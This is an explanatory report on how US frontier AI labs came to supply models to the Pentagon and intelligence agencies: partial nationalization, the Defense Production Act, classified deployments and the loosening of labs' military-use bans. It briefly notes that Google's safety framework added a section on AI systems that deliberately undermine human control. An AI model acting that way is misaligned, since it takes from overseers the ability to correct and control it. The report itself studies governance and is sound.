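# Frontier AI Labs in US National-Security Work since 2024: Partial Nationalization and What Happened to Safety Rules

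## What partial nationalization means and how classified AI work is set up

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), and xAI (Grok). Since 2024 all four have supplied models to the US military or intelligence agencies under contract, in some cases for use on classified networks. Their main customer is the Defense Department, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. These contracts have started an argument about who controls a private company's model once the government relies on it.

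Some observers describe the result as partial nationalization, meaning that the state controls some of a private lab's decisions without owning the lab. These decisions are what customers may do with a model, how the model behaves, when the lab may release it, and who works on it. This is a working definition. No statute defines the term, and writers who prefer the label "soft nationalization" draw the boundary in different places.

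### From customer to owner

At the mild end of the range, a government agency pays for access to a model, often through an "other transaction agreement", a flexible type of defence contract exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. A lab that dislikes the terms can refuse them and lose only the sale.

That changes once one side depends heavily on the other. A lab may build its plans around defence revenue, or a military command may build its software around one lab's model. The side that would suffer less from a break has more leverage, so dependence alone does not show that the state is in control.

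A government can also issue a supply-chain-risk designation, a legal finding that lets it exclude a company's products on national-security grounds, as the Trump administration did to Anthropic in 2026. The harm can extend beyond lost government sales, because other contractors may drop the company too.

A further step gives the state a say over model releases. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that asks labs to let federal reviewers see their strongest models up to 30 days before launch. Because participation is voluntary, the order gives the government an early look but no veto. Stronger forms of control include compelled production, government shareholdings and outright takeover. The US government has gone that far before, when it turned bankrupt railways into Conrail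 in 1976 and took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. Its core provisions let the president make a company accept a defence contract and fill it before other orders, and let him allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. The Act excludes employment contracts, so the government could use it to put the Pentagon ahead of a lab's other customers but not to conscript the lab's researchers. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the government used the Act to redirect medical supplies during the COVID pandemic and later to build domestic supply chains for strategic minerals, mostly by making such work profitable. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Act to require developers of powerful models to give the government safety-test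 results and details of large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Writers disagree about how much power the Act gives the government over AI labs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might compel companies to accept contracts and direct so much computing hardware to a government project that nobody outside it could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their shareholders, but the effect would be close to nationalization. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) interprets the Act as mostly a rule about which orders companies must fill first, and adds that a government would want willing partners for this kind of work.

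The disagreement matters most for safety rules. The Act can plausibly make a lab sell the Pentagon more of what it already sells. It is much less clear whether the Act can make a lab retrain a model to stop refusing certain requests, or sell without its usual conditions. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, its regulations under the Act let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. The main question in a lawsuit would probably be whether a retrained model counts as the same item. Claw Times, citing The Atlantic, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic in early 2026.

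### Does the government own part of a frontier lab?

On the public evidence to late November 2026, the US government has not taken a stake in any frontier AI lab, though the Trump administration has taken stakes in many other companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* uses a count from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes the practice. The biggest holding is about 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

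Among the labs, OpenAI has come closest to partial government ownership. In July 2026 it was in talks to give the government a 5% stake, worth nearly $43 billion at its valuation then, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every large American developer to put the same share into a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. Such a fund would probably need an act of Congress. Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration, according to CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*, a Reuters story that repeats claims from another outlet's unnamed sources.

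Officials have since disagreed about government stakes. Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said "I hope not" when an interviewer asked about the idea in September, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. In late November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* still described the OpenAI stake as something Altman had discussed proposing.

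Owning shares in a lab would not by itself determine who controls it. The government's Intel stake came without a board seat. In U.S. Steel it has a "golden share", which SAN describes as a veto, without equity, over decisions such as plant closures. A 5% stake in OpenAI held through a dividend fund might give the Pentagon less influence over the company than an ordinary contract does. The legal basis for taking stakes is also questionable. The Commerce Department arranged 27 of the 41 deals, and Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* points out that the CHIPS Act, the semiconductor subsidy law that the administration often cites, does not expressly authorize the department to take stock.

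### What the forecasters expected

The best-known forecast came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IV. The Project* claims that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most mental work.) On ownership, the chapter is milder than the new Manhattan Project that readers tend to remember. Aschenbrenner says the project need not be "literal nationalization" and expects something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of cloud companies, labs and government that the labs join more or less voluntarily. He expects stricter control over staff, with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site under extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and with less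 freedom to leave.

He assumes that AI much smarter than people would decide wars. If so, he argues, no chief executive should command it, and no start-up could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. He also thinks competing labs would race through the dangerous period instead of slowing down together, although he admits he is not confident that a government would handle it competently. The argument depends on how powerful the technology becomes and how soon. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by 21 May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for such a project. Some of the forecast's dates have yet to arrive.

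Within months, Cheng and Katzke (2024), two analysts at the research group Convergence Analysis, offered a rival picture in *Soft Nationalization*. They argued that the government would get what it wanted without a takeover. Companies such as Google and Microsoft are each worth more than a trillion dollars and have tied their AI labs tightly into the rest of their business, and American policymakers credit private competition for the country's lead. Cheng and Katzke therefore expected the government to adopt smaller measures, one after another, as its worries grew. The paper catalogues thirteen sets of these measures, each running from light to heavy, without recommending any. The personnel measures, for example, range from security clearances for key researchers to government employment, which in the extreme case would mean conscription.

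*Soft Nationalization* includes limits on use in its catalogue, under which the state would prohibit risky applications such as autonomous weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. In the 2026 dispute, the vendor insisted on limits of that sort and the Pentagon wanted them removed. The catalogue fits a state that restricts a lab much better than one that objects to the lab's own restrictions.

A reader on LessWrong objected that the case against full takeover treats AI as a normal technology, and that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would get around the legal and financial obstacles. The reply, in the comments under *Soft Nationalization*, was that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it, and that Washington probably wants control only over matters such as cyber operations, weapons and keeping the technology from China. The reply answers the point about motive but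 concedes that a bad enough scare could change the result.

Later work mostly emphasized government control rather than ownership. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists nationalization, a separate state project and a public-private partnership as routes to a national project, without saying which is most likely. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) holds that governments always end up controlling the strategic uses of a technology that shifts military power, and can do so without owning it. The Cairo Review describes control escalating from visibility (reporting and testing) to conditional permission (gated deployments, trusted users) and then to operational integration (classified development, priority access to chips). It judges that soft nationalization is "already underway" and that the main dispute is now over authority to release models.

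Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, goes further and counts subsidies, export controls, procurement dependence and the allocation of computing power as nationalization. That definition is too broad to be useful, because it implies that most of the defence industry was nationalized decades ago. In March 2026 Altman said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

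### Two other readings

All this may be ordinary procurement. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* argues from history that armies cannot fight without electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet the government stayed "a mere customer" in each of these industries, and often not the largest one. Nationalizing them would have cost a lot and added little security. A military that sets its own requirements and changes supplier when it cannot agree on terms is acting like an ordinary buyer. The analogy holds as long as a lab can refuse the military's terms and lose only the contract. It weakens if the state punishes refusal through the lab's other customers, or starts to decide what the lab sells to everyone else.

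The opposite worry is that the state is the weaker party. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) trace a long decline in the military's capacity to build and maintain its own technology. As a result, they argue, it rents AI that it cannot properly inspect or easily replace. Their clearest example is the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform. Taxpayers paid for its development, but the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise, especially on data.

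Both kinds of pressure can operate at once. The Cairo Review lists military dependence among the triggers for tighter control, since a state that cannot do without a model will demand guaranteed access and the power to override its maker. Such dependence explains why the Pentagon would push for control, but not whether it or the lab would prevail.

Five questions help to sort this out, and the answers to them need not move together:

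- **Who owns the lab?** Shares, board seats and vetoes count here. A contract does not.
- **Who decides the uses?** If the lab can forbid a lawful use and make the ban stick, it still holds this decision.
- **Who sets the model's behaviour?** Someone chooses what the model refuses, what it is willing to discuss and which version runs.
- **Who can inspect?** This covers the model's test results before release and the records of what people do with it afterwards.
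- **Who staffs the work?** Government vetting decides which of a lab's employees may see a classified project at all.

### Inside a classified network

The US government classifies information by how much its disclosure would harm national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. It further restricts some of the most sensitive intelligence to people approved for a particular compartment, who may read it only in specially secured rooms. Separate networks carry information at different levels. The military's main Secret network is SIPRNet, and JWICS carries Top Secret intelligence. Neither connects to the public internet.

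The Defense Department's Impact Levels set how strictly a cloud provider must protect the department's data. Impact Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, including unclassified systems that serve national security. Impact Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. Top Secret work falls outside the scale and follows the intelligence agencies' rules. A chatbot approved for Level 5 may therefore serve many military staff without handling classified information, so a lab's announcement of defence work is hard to interpret unless it gives the level.

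A model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, plus the software that runs them. In ordinary commercial use, the weights sit on servers that the lab or its cloud partner operates, and customers send requests over the internet. The lab can screen requests, keep logs, suspend a customer and replace the model overnight.

A model used on classified data has to be installed inside the closed network that holds the data. Staff copy a chosen version onto physical media, or send it through a device that passes data in only one direction, and scan it for malicious code. People with clearances, often employees of a cloud provider whose data centres the government has approved for classified data, load it onto machines inside the network. Security officials then test the system and authorize it. Users usually work with the model through another product; Toh and Mullins list language models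 from Anthropic and OpenAI among the tools in the Maven Smart System. Staff have to repeat most of these steps for each update, so classified users may be running an older version than the public has.

The lab gets back very little information about how its model is used on classified systems. A question that contains classified information is itself classified, and the answer generally is too, so the logs cannot go to the lab's ordinary trust-and-safety team. The lab may never learn that someone used the model for a forbidden purpose, and if it did, it could not switch off the account from outside. A contract can partly fix this, for instance by letting lab engineers with security clearances work on site or review samples of use. The details vary between contracts, and most remain secret.

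### Rules, safeguards and clearances

A usage policy is a lab's published rules on what customers may do with its models. A government customer may negotiate different terms, in which case the contract governs. A use limit is a contract clause that forbids or restricts a particular use. A vendor that cannot see how a customer uses its models has to trust the customer to follow these terms.

A closed network affects the two kinds of technical safeguards differently. A model-level safeguard is a restriction trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse help with biological weapons. It is part of the weights, so it still applies on a closed network unless the lab has trained a different version for the government or someone with access to the weights retrains them. A deployment safeguard operates outside the model, such as a classifier that screens requests or people who review logs.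 The lab can ship a classifier with the model, but someone inside the network, usually an employee of the government or one of its contractors, must keep it switched on and act on its alerts.

Labs also have safety frameworks, policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, whose thresholds cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. These frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so domestic surveillance or a lethal drone can fall entirely outside them, and a lab could drop a use limit on either without breaching its framework. A lab could also keep its use limits and still breach its framework, if the framework assumes monitoring that a classified installation does not allow.

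Anyone checking this work from the inside needs a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation that can take months. Generally only US citizens qualify, and many of the labs' researchers are not citizens. The company also needs its own clearance to hold classified material. A cleared employee sees only what their job requires and signs a lifelong secrecy agreement. A safety researcher who finds a problem in classified use can report it through cleared channels, but cannot publish it or describe it to uncleared colleagues.

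## 2024 to early 2025: labs relax their bans and the first models reach classified networks

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's published rules and the licence for Meta's Llama models both banned military use, and Google had promised since 2018 not to build AI for weapons. By early February 2025, OpenAI and Google had dropped those commitments, and Meta had made an exception for American defence users. Anthropic had made a narrower exception, for intelligence analysis. Over the same thirteen months, the first large language models went onto classified networks, mostly through larger contractors already approved by the government to work there.

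### What the labs changed, and why

OpenAI was the first lab to relax its ban, on 10 January 2024. Until then, its usage policy had banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the new policy dropped the words "military and warfare" and told users not to harm themselves or others, giving "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI had not announced the deletion. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) confirms the date but describes the edit only as making the rules clearer and more specific to each service.

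Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first said the change was for clarity, because a principle like not harming others is easy to remember and apply. He later added that OpenAI wanted some national-security work and already had plans for cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI also told Army Technology that the old wording had left it unclear whether such projects were allowed. That may well be true of the DARPA work, but OpenAI could have fixed the problem by adding a sentence about cyber defence. Deleting the phrase instead opened the way to any military work short of weapons and injury. When The Intercept asked whether the ban on harm still covered all military use, Felix declined to say. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, predicted that OpenAI would now be able to support military operations as long as it defined weapons narrowly.

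Anthropic left its general policy in place and wrote exceptions into contracts. It described them in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, which is undated but was online by 26 June 2024. The exceptions let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as tracing human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. It said it made the exceptions because governments have their own missions and legal powers, and because early warning of an attack gives diplomats time to prevent it.

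Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists what the company considers when choosing these customers: whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes, how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has, and whether the agency will keep talking to Anthropic. Domestic surveillance is among the uses that remain prohibited. The exceptions apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier of the Responsible Scaling Policy below the one at which Anthropic requires stricter safeguards against catastrophic misuse. This unusual link between a use limit and a safety framework obliges Anthropic to reconsider before giving an agency a more dangerous model on these terms. The version dated 16 March 2026 still limited the exceptions to Level 2 models.

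Meta's position was different because it publishes Llama's weights. Anyone can download and run the model, so Meta controls its use only through a licence. Meta's *Use policy* for Llama 3 prohibits "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national-security agencies and to more than a dozen companies that work for them. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) confirms the date. The ban still applied to everyone else, and the Llama 4 licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, repeats it.

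In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, based his argument mainly on competition with China. He claimed that an open model would become the world's standard whether or not the United States took part, so it should be an American one. He said the countries using the technology were responsible for using it ethically and lawfully. His examples went further than any use Anthropic had publicly permitted. In one, Meta's partner Scale AI was adapting Llama for teams that plan operations and look for adversaries' vulnerabilities.

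Google came last, on 4 February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). It had written its original principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then named four kinds of AI that it would not build:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
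- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Even then Google said it would go on working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Google's new principles, in *Responsible AI*, replace that list with three broad aims (innovation, responsible development and collaboration) and do not mention that the prohibitions have been removed. Google's reasons were global competition for AI leadership, the belief that democracies should lead, and the wish to work with governments on AI that supports national security. The 2018 principles promised to weigh benefits against risks for every application, but ruled out weapons whatever the benefits. The 2025 principles keep the weighing,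 drop the exclusions, and say that Google's work will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the remaining reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is harsh, but the law of armed conflict permits most weapons, so Google could build them and still keep its promise to respect international law.

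In the same announcement, Google loosened its rules on military use and strengthened its safety framework for catastrophic risks. The updated framework recommends better protection against theft of the company's models, sets out a procedure for preventing misuse of dangerous capabilities, and adds a section on systems that deliberately undermine human control.

The four companies kept different amounts of control. Anthropic had to agree to each exception, so it could refuse the next one. Meta had permitted a whole class of users to run a model it could not recall. OpenAI and Google had replaced fairly plain bans with general language, which each company would interpret case by case and mostly in private.

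No public evidence shows that an agency demanded any of these changes. Three of the four came before Trump took office, so his return cannot explain the general direction. The simplest explanation is that the labs wanted the work, as Felix more or less said. By this report's definition of partial nationalization, the state had not yet taken over any decision about how the models were used.

### The first classified installations

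GPT-4 was the first frontier model to reach a classified network, through Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. On 2 May 2024 Microsoft switched on a GPT-4-based model in a cloud with no internet connection, so that US intelligence agencies could analyse top-secret information. In *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, Manson (2024) reports that Microsoft's William Chappell claimed no major language model had run in full isolation before. His team had spent 18 months on the project and overhauled an AI supercomputer in Iowa. The model could read the files an analyst gave it but did not learn from them, so secret material could not become part of the model and appear in its answers to other people.

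About 10,000 people could potentially use the system, but the intelligence agencies had not yet tested and accredited it when Microsoft announced it. "Deployed" meant that the model was running, not necessarily that analysts relied on it. The timing is also awkward for OpenAI, because the project began in 2022 and the company's ban on "military and warfare" uses lasted until January 2024. Intelligence analysis may not count as warfare, but Microsoft, a partner with its own government business, was preparing to serve intelligence agencies while OpenAI's public policy was at its strictest.

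Claude became available to government agencies through Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and then through Palantir. By June 2024 Anthropic had put Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet in the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community, a catalogue from which agencies can obtain software, and in AWS GovCloud, which Amazon runs for sensitive but unclassified government work. The marketplace listing does not show that any agency used Claude on secret data.

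In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that customers could use Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform, in an environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation, which covers information up to Secret. According to Business Wire's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*, Claude ran on Amazon's SageMaker service and Palantir hosted the environment. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) lists uses the companies described, including document review and helping officials make quick decisions while keeping "their decision-making authorities". All of this comes from the vendors, who did not name any agency or say how many users there were.

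Llama spread less visibly, since contractors could build it into their own products. Lockheed Martin (2024) put it in LMText Navigator, a tool for working through large amounts of data on the company's own premises. Clegg also mentioned an IBM product that brought Llama to data centres that national-security agencies manage themselves, but he didn't say whether those data centres handled classified information.

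OpenAI made its two direct moves into national-security work at the end of this period. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of military drones and sensors, to improve systems that detect and respond to attacking drones. OpenAI presented the work as defensive. The companies planned to train models on Anduril's data about drone threats. They named no classified network, so the deal is better evidence of how OpenAI interpreted its weapons rule than of its models running on classified systems. The deal fit Suchman's January prediction well.

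The other agreement was with the US national laboratories. On 30 January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to put one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories responsible for American nuclear weapons, would share the machine, which Los Alamos planned to run on a classified network. The work was to include nuclear security. OpenAI said that its security-cleared researchers would advise on safety and that it would review uses selectively. On paper, this gave OpenAI more visibility into classified use than it had with GPT-4 in Microsoft's top-secret cloud, but in February 2025 the arrangement was still a plan.

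### An earlier start for Anthropic?

Journalist Jack Poulson dates Anthropic's intelligence work earlier than any of these announcements. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, he writes that Anthropic has collaborated with the CIA and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023, and that it hired a former Palantir employee to pitch to US intelligence agencies, including for military targeting.

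The evidence for this claim is thin. Poulson makes it in a single sentence of an article about something else and cites only his own earlier reporting, with no document or named witness. "Collaborated" could mean a paid contract or a few trial accounts. The claim is plausible, since the CIA, according to Manson, launched a ChatGPT-like service for unclassified work in 2023 and wanted one for secret data, but that is not evidence that it worked with Anthropic in particular.

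The claim remains unconfirmed, and outsiders would also struggle to check it. Poulson explains that other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon favours for AI, do not appear on the government's main spending website, and that the Trump administration has made the older procurement database harder to search. If the claim is right, Anthropic was working with intelligence agencies at least six months before it told the public about its exceptions.

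### The limits the government set itself

For a few months the government had a published list of its own. On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, which told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced models faster. It also made the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, the main contact for labs that volunteered their models for testing before release. An accompanying framework set out what agencies could not do with AI in national-security systems. They could not use it to:

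- track or target people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, sex, religion and similar traits;
- infer someone's emotional state from personal data without a lawful and justified reason;
- infer religion, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
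- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight;
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence reports based only on AI output without a sufficient warning to readers;
- remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

A second tier covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue if they assessed the risks, tested the system and kept people in charge. An agency's chief AI officer could waive those precautions in writing.

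Many of the prohibitions have a qualifier such as "unlawfully" or "solely", so they add little to existing law. The framework also only loosely restricted the two uses that Anthropic later refused to allow, mass domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. It prohibited tracking people only if the sole reason was that they had exercised their rights, and it did not ban autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon regulates through its own directive. A lab that wanted firm limits on either use needed to put them in its contract.

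The list may no longer be binding. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had called for the memorandum. Three days later he ordered officials to review everything done under that order and to suspend or rescind whatever obstructed his policy of American AI dominance. Neither step cancelled the memorandum, and the White House announced no replacement in the following weeks. The prohibitions therefore remained formally in place into early 2025, but agencies had been told to expect changes. Because the framework was presidential policy and not a statute, a president could withdraw it without Congress, and nobody outside the government could go to court to enforce it.

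### Taking the rules through a middleman

In 2024 the labs spoke as if their own rules would still apply when the government used their models. Anthropic said publicly that, apart from its exceptions, all its restrictions still applied to government customers. Felix said that OpenAI's ban on weapons and injury covered any use, "including by the military". This was a reasonable belief at the time because the agencies wanted the models, the labs could decline to sell, the government was writing its own prohibitions, and no agency had publicly objected to a vendor's limits.

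Anthropic's rules were hard to enforce on classified networks. Its *Usage Policy* says that its Trust and Safety team will monitor for violations and that the company may slow, suspend or end a violator's access. The team cannot monitor use on a Secret network, because the logs stay inside it. Under the Palantir arrangement, analysts also reached Claude through another company's software, which may add data and instructions to a question before Claude receives it.

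The contracts had a similar gap. Anthropic's exceptions describe agreements with government customers, but an agency that obtained Claude through Palantir was Palantir's customer. To bind the agency to a use limit, Palantir would have to include the limit in its own terms and then enforce it against a client that much of its business depends on. The companies did not publish those terms.

Better access to the requests would have solved only part of the problem. Anthropic allowed analysts to use Claude to warn of military activity but forbade its use with weapons. A summary of reports about troop movements could serve either purpose, and the person who asked for it might not know which. To find out, Anthropic would have needed to know how the summary was used.

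The labs accepted this because they had little choice if they wanted to enter the market quickly. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes Meta and Anthropic as relying on contractors to meet the security and procurement requirements. Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies with Impact Level 6 accreditation. Microsoft was likewise the intermediary between OpenAI and the intelligence agencies. Meta knew even less about its users, since a contractor with its own copy of Llama could retrain it, including what it refused to do, without telling Meta.

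Anthropic's published criteria for choosing an agency included the agency's willingness to stay in dialogue with the company. Working through Palantir meant that Anthropic would depend on a contractor for part of that dialogue. Claude later reached the Maven Smart System, the military's targeting platform, through Palantir.

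## July 2025: the four $200 million Defense Department contracts

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department began signing agreements directly with the labs, as well as with the contractors that resold their models. OpenAI's came first, on 16 June. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) added Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. According to CDAO (2025), each of the four companies could receive up to $200 million to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself instead of answering one question. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) pointed out that the office did not say which missions the work would support.

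### Large ceilings, small commitments

The Pentagon and the companies emphasized different parts of the work. OpenAI (2025) mentioned health care for military families, purchasing data and cyber defence. The Pentagon's notice covered both "warfighting and enterprise domains", and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* quotes an unnamed official who expected the work to "increase Joint Force lethality". The year before, the same office had listed warfighting uses for AI that ranged from logistics and planning to weapons development and autonomous systems. OpenAI said every use had to comply with its usage policies, and a spokesperson added that these prohibited developing or using weapons. Both accounts can be true only if the Pentagon did not use OpenAI's models for the weapons items on that list.

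Anthropic announced a two-year agreement to build prototypes fine-tuned, or further trained, on Defense Department data. The company cited its "strict usage policies" as one reason Claude suited sensitive work. Google offered its AI chips, software for building agents and cloud infrastructure in the United States, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*. xAI launched a government product line the same day, which GovCon Wire lists as including custom national-security models, on-site engineers and models for classified environments. xAI's award came shortly after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Trump had also threatened to cancel the government contracts of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, during a public quarrel.

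The $200 million was a limit on spending, and the government committed about 1% of it at signing. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, according to the notice reproduced in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards. HigherGov lists the same sum for Anthropic and Google. The next notice in the numbered series, reproduced in EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025), is for a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. This is probably xAI's contracting company, since the date, terms and numbering all fit, but the notice does not mention xAI.

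On these figures, OpenAI's award was one of the big Pentagon technology contracts that advertise a huge total and guarantee little of it, although Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted it with them. At the time, OpenAI claimed annual recurring revenue of $10 billion, so the committed money equalled less than two hours of its revenue. Financial dependence therefore cannot explain much about what the labs accepted in 2025, though the prospect of larger contracts later might.

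HigherGov's public entry for OpenAI's award, last modified on 31 March 2026, still showed about $2 million. Since signing, the government had extended the end date by a year and raised the value by one dollar. By then OpenAI had agreed to put its models on classified networks under an amended version of the same deal. The money for that work may come through another agreement, or the government may not have reported it.

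### How an other transaction agreement works

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets rules on competition, pricing, accounting and audits. Other transaction agreements fall outside it. Congress allowed the Pentagon to buy prototypes this way partly to attract companies that would not accept the ordinary rules. The two sides negotiate the terms, including who owns the results and, if the vendor insists, what the customer may not do with them. The usual condition is that a company new to traditional defence contracting plays a significant part, and the OpenAI record lists the agreement on that basis.

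If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, it can give the same company a production contract without a second competition. OpenAI told DefenseScoop that its project could lead to a follow-on production agreement. A $2 million experiment could decide who got a much larger contract, which gave the labs a good reason to join even if the first payment was insignificant to them.

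This speed comes with less oversight. The Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from losing bidders on ordinary contracts, generally does not review the award of these agreements. According to Infobae, summarizing a Wired investigation, the Pentagon can spend up to $500 million on a single agreement without notifying Congress. Each of the four was well below that figure, although their combined ceiling was $800 million. Because the Pentagon announced these awards, the threshold matters more for later changes. An amendment could alter what the models were for without bringing the value near $500 million.

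DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* mistakenly calls the awards indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, an ordinary type in which an agency places orders over time. The award notices all describe fixed-amount prototype agreements.

Procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman argues that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws or regulations (George Washington University, *Media Tip Sheet*, 2026). She doubts that this "regulation by contract" suits questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her point applies especially to other transaction agreements, which have fewer standard terms and negotiated terms that the public seldom sees.

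HigherGov's *HB00012690001* records a one-year other transaction agreement between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, for "AI platform training", starting on 16 October 2025. "Training" here probably means teaching staff to use OpenAI's products, since the entry carries the government's code for information-technology training. The government committed the full $3.5 million, more than it had committed under the CDAO contract. Poulson calls it OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government and says it went effectively unnoticed. Readers need a government account to see the official record. Poulson also notes that Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's board, once led Cyber Command, though that alone does not show he had any part in the award.

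The CDAO's Tradewinds programme makes such purchases faster still. A company submits a video of up to five minutes explaining how its product meets one of the Pentagon's listed needs. A panel reviews the videos at least once a month and places the ones it accepts in an online marketplace open only to people with government or military email addresses. Those products count as having already competed, so officials can skip many of the usual competition requirements. One defence official told Wired that some awards had taken less than a week.

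OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all take part in Tradewinds, but none has confirmed that it won its 2025 contract that way. Infobae reports that in its list of needs for the last Biden-era cycle, the Pentagon asked for products that promoted a culture of responsible AI and provided guardrails. In 2026 it put more weight on lethality and on agents that help select targets.

### What the companies agreed to do

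Details of the agreements became public in September 2026, when The Intercept reported on records it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of records, many of them heavily redacted. They include paperwork from the July 2025 deals with all four companies, later amendments, and one contract covering OpenAI's classified deployment.

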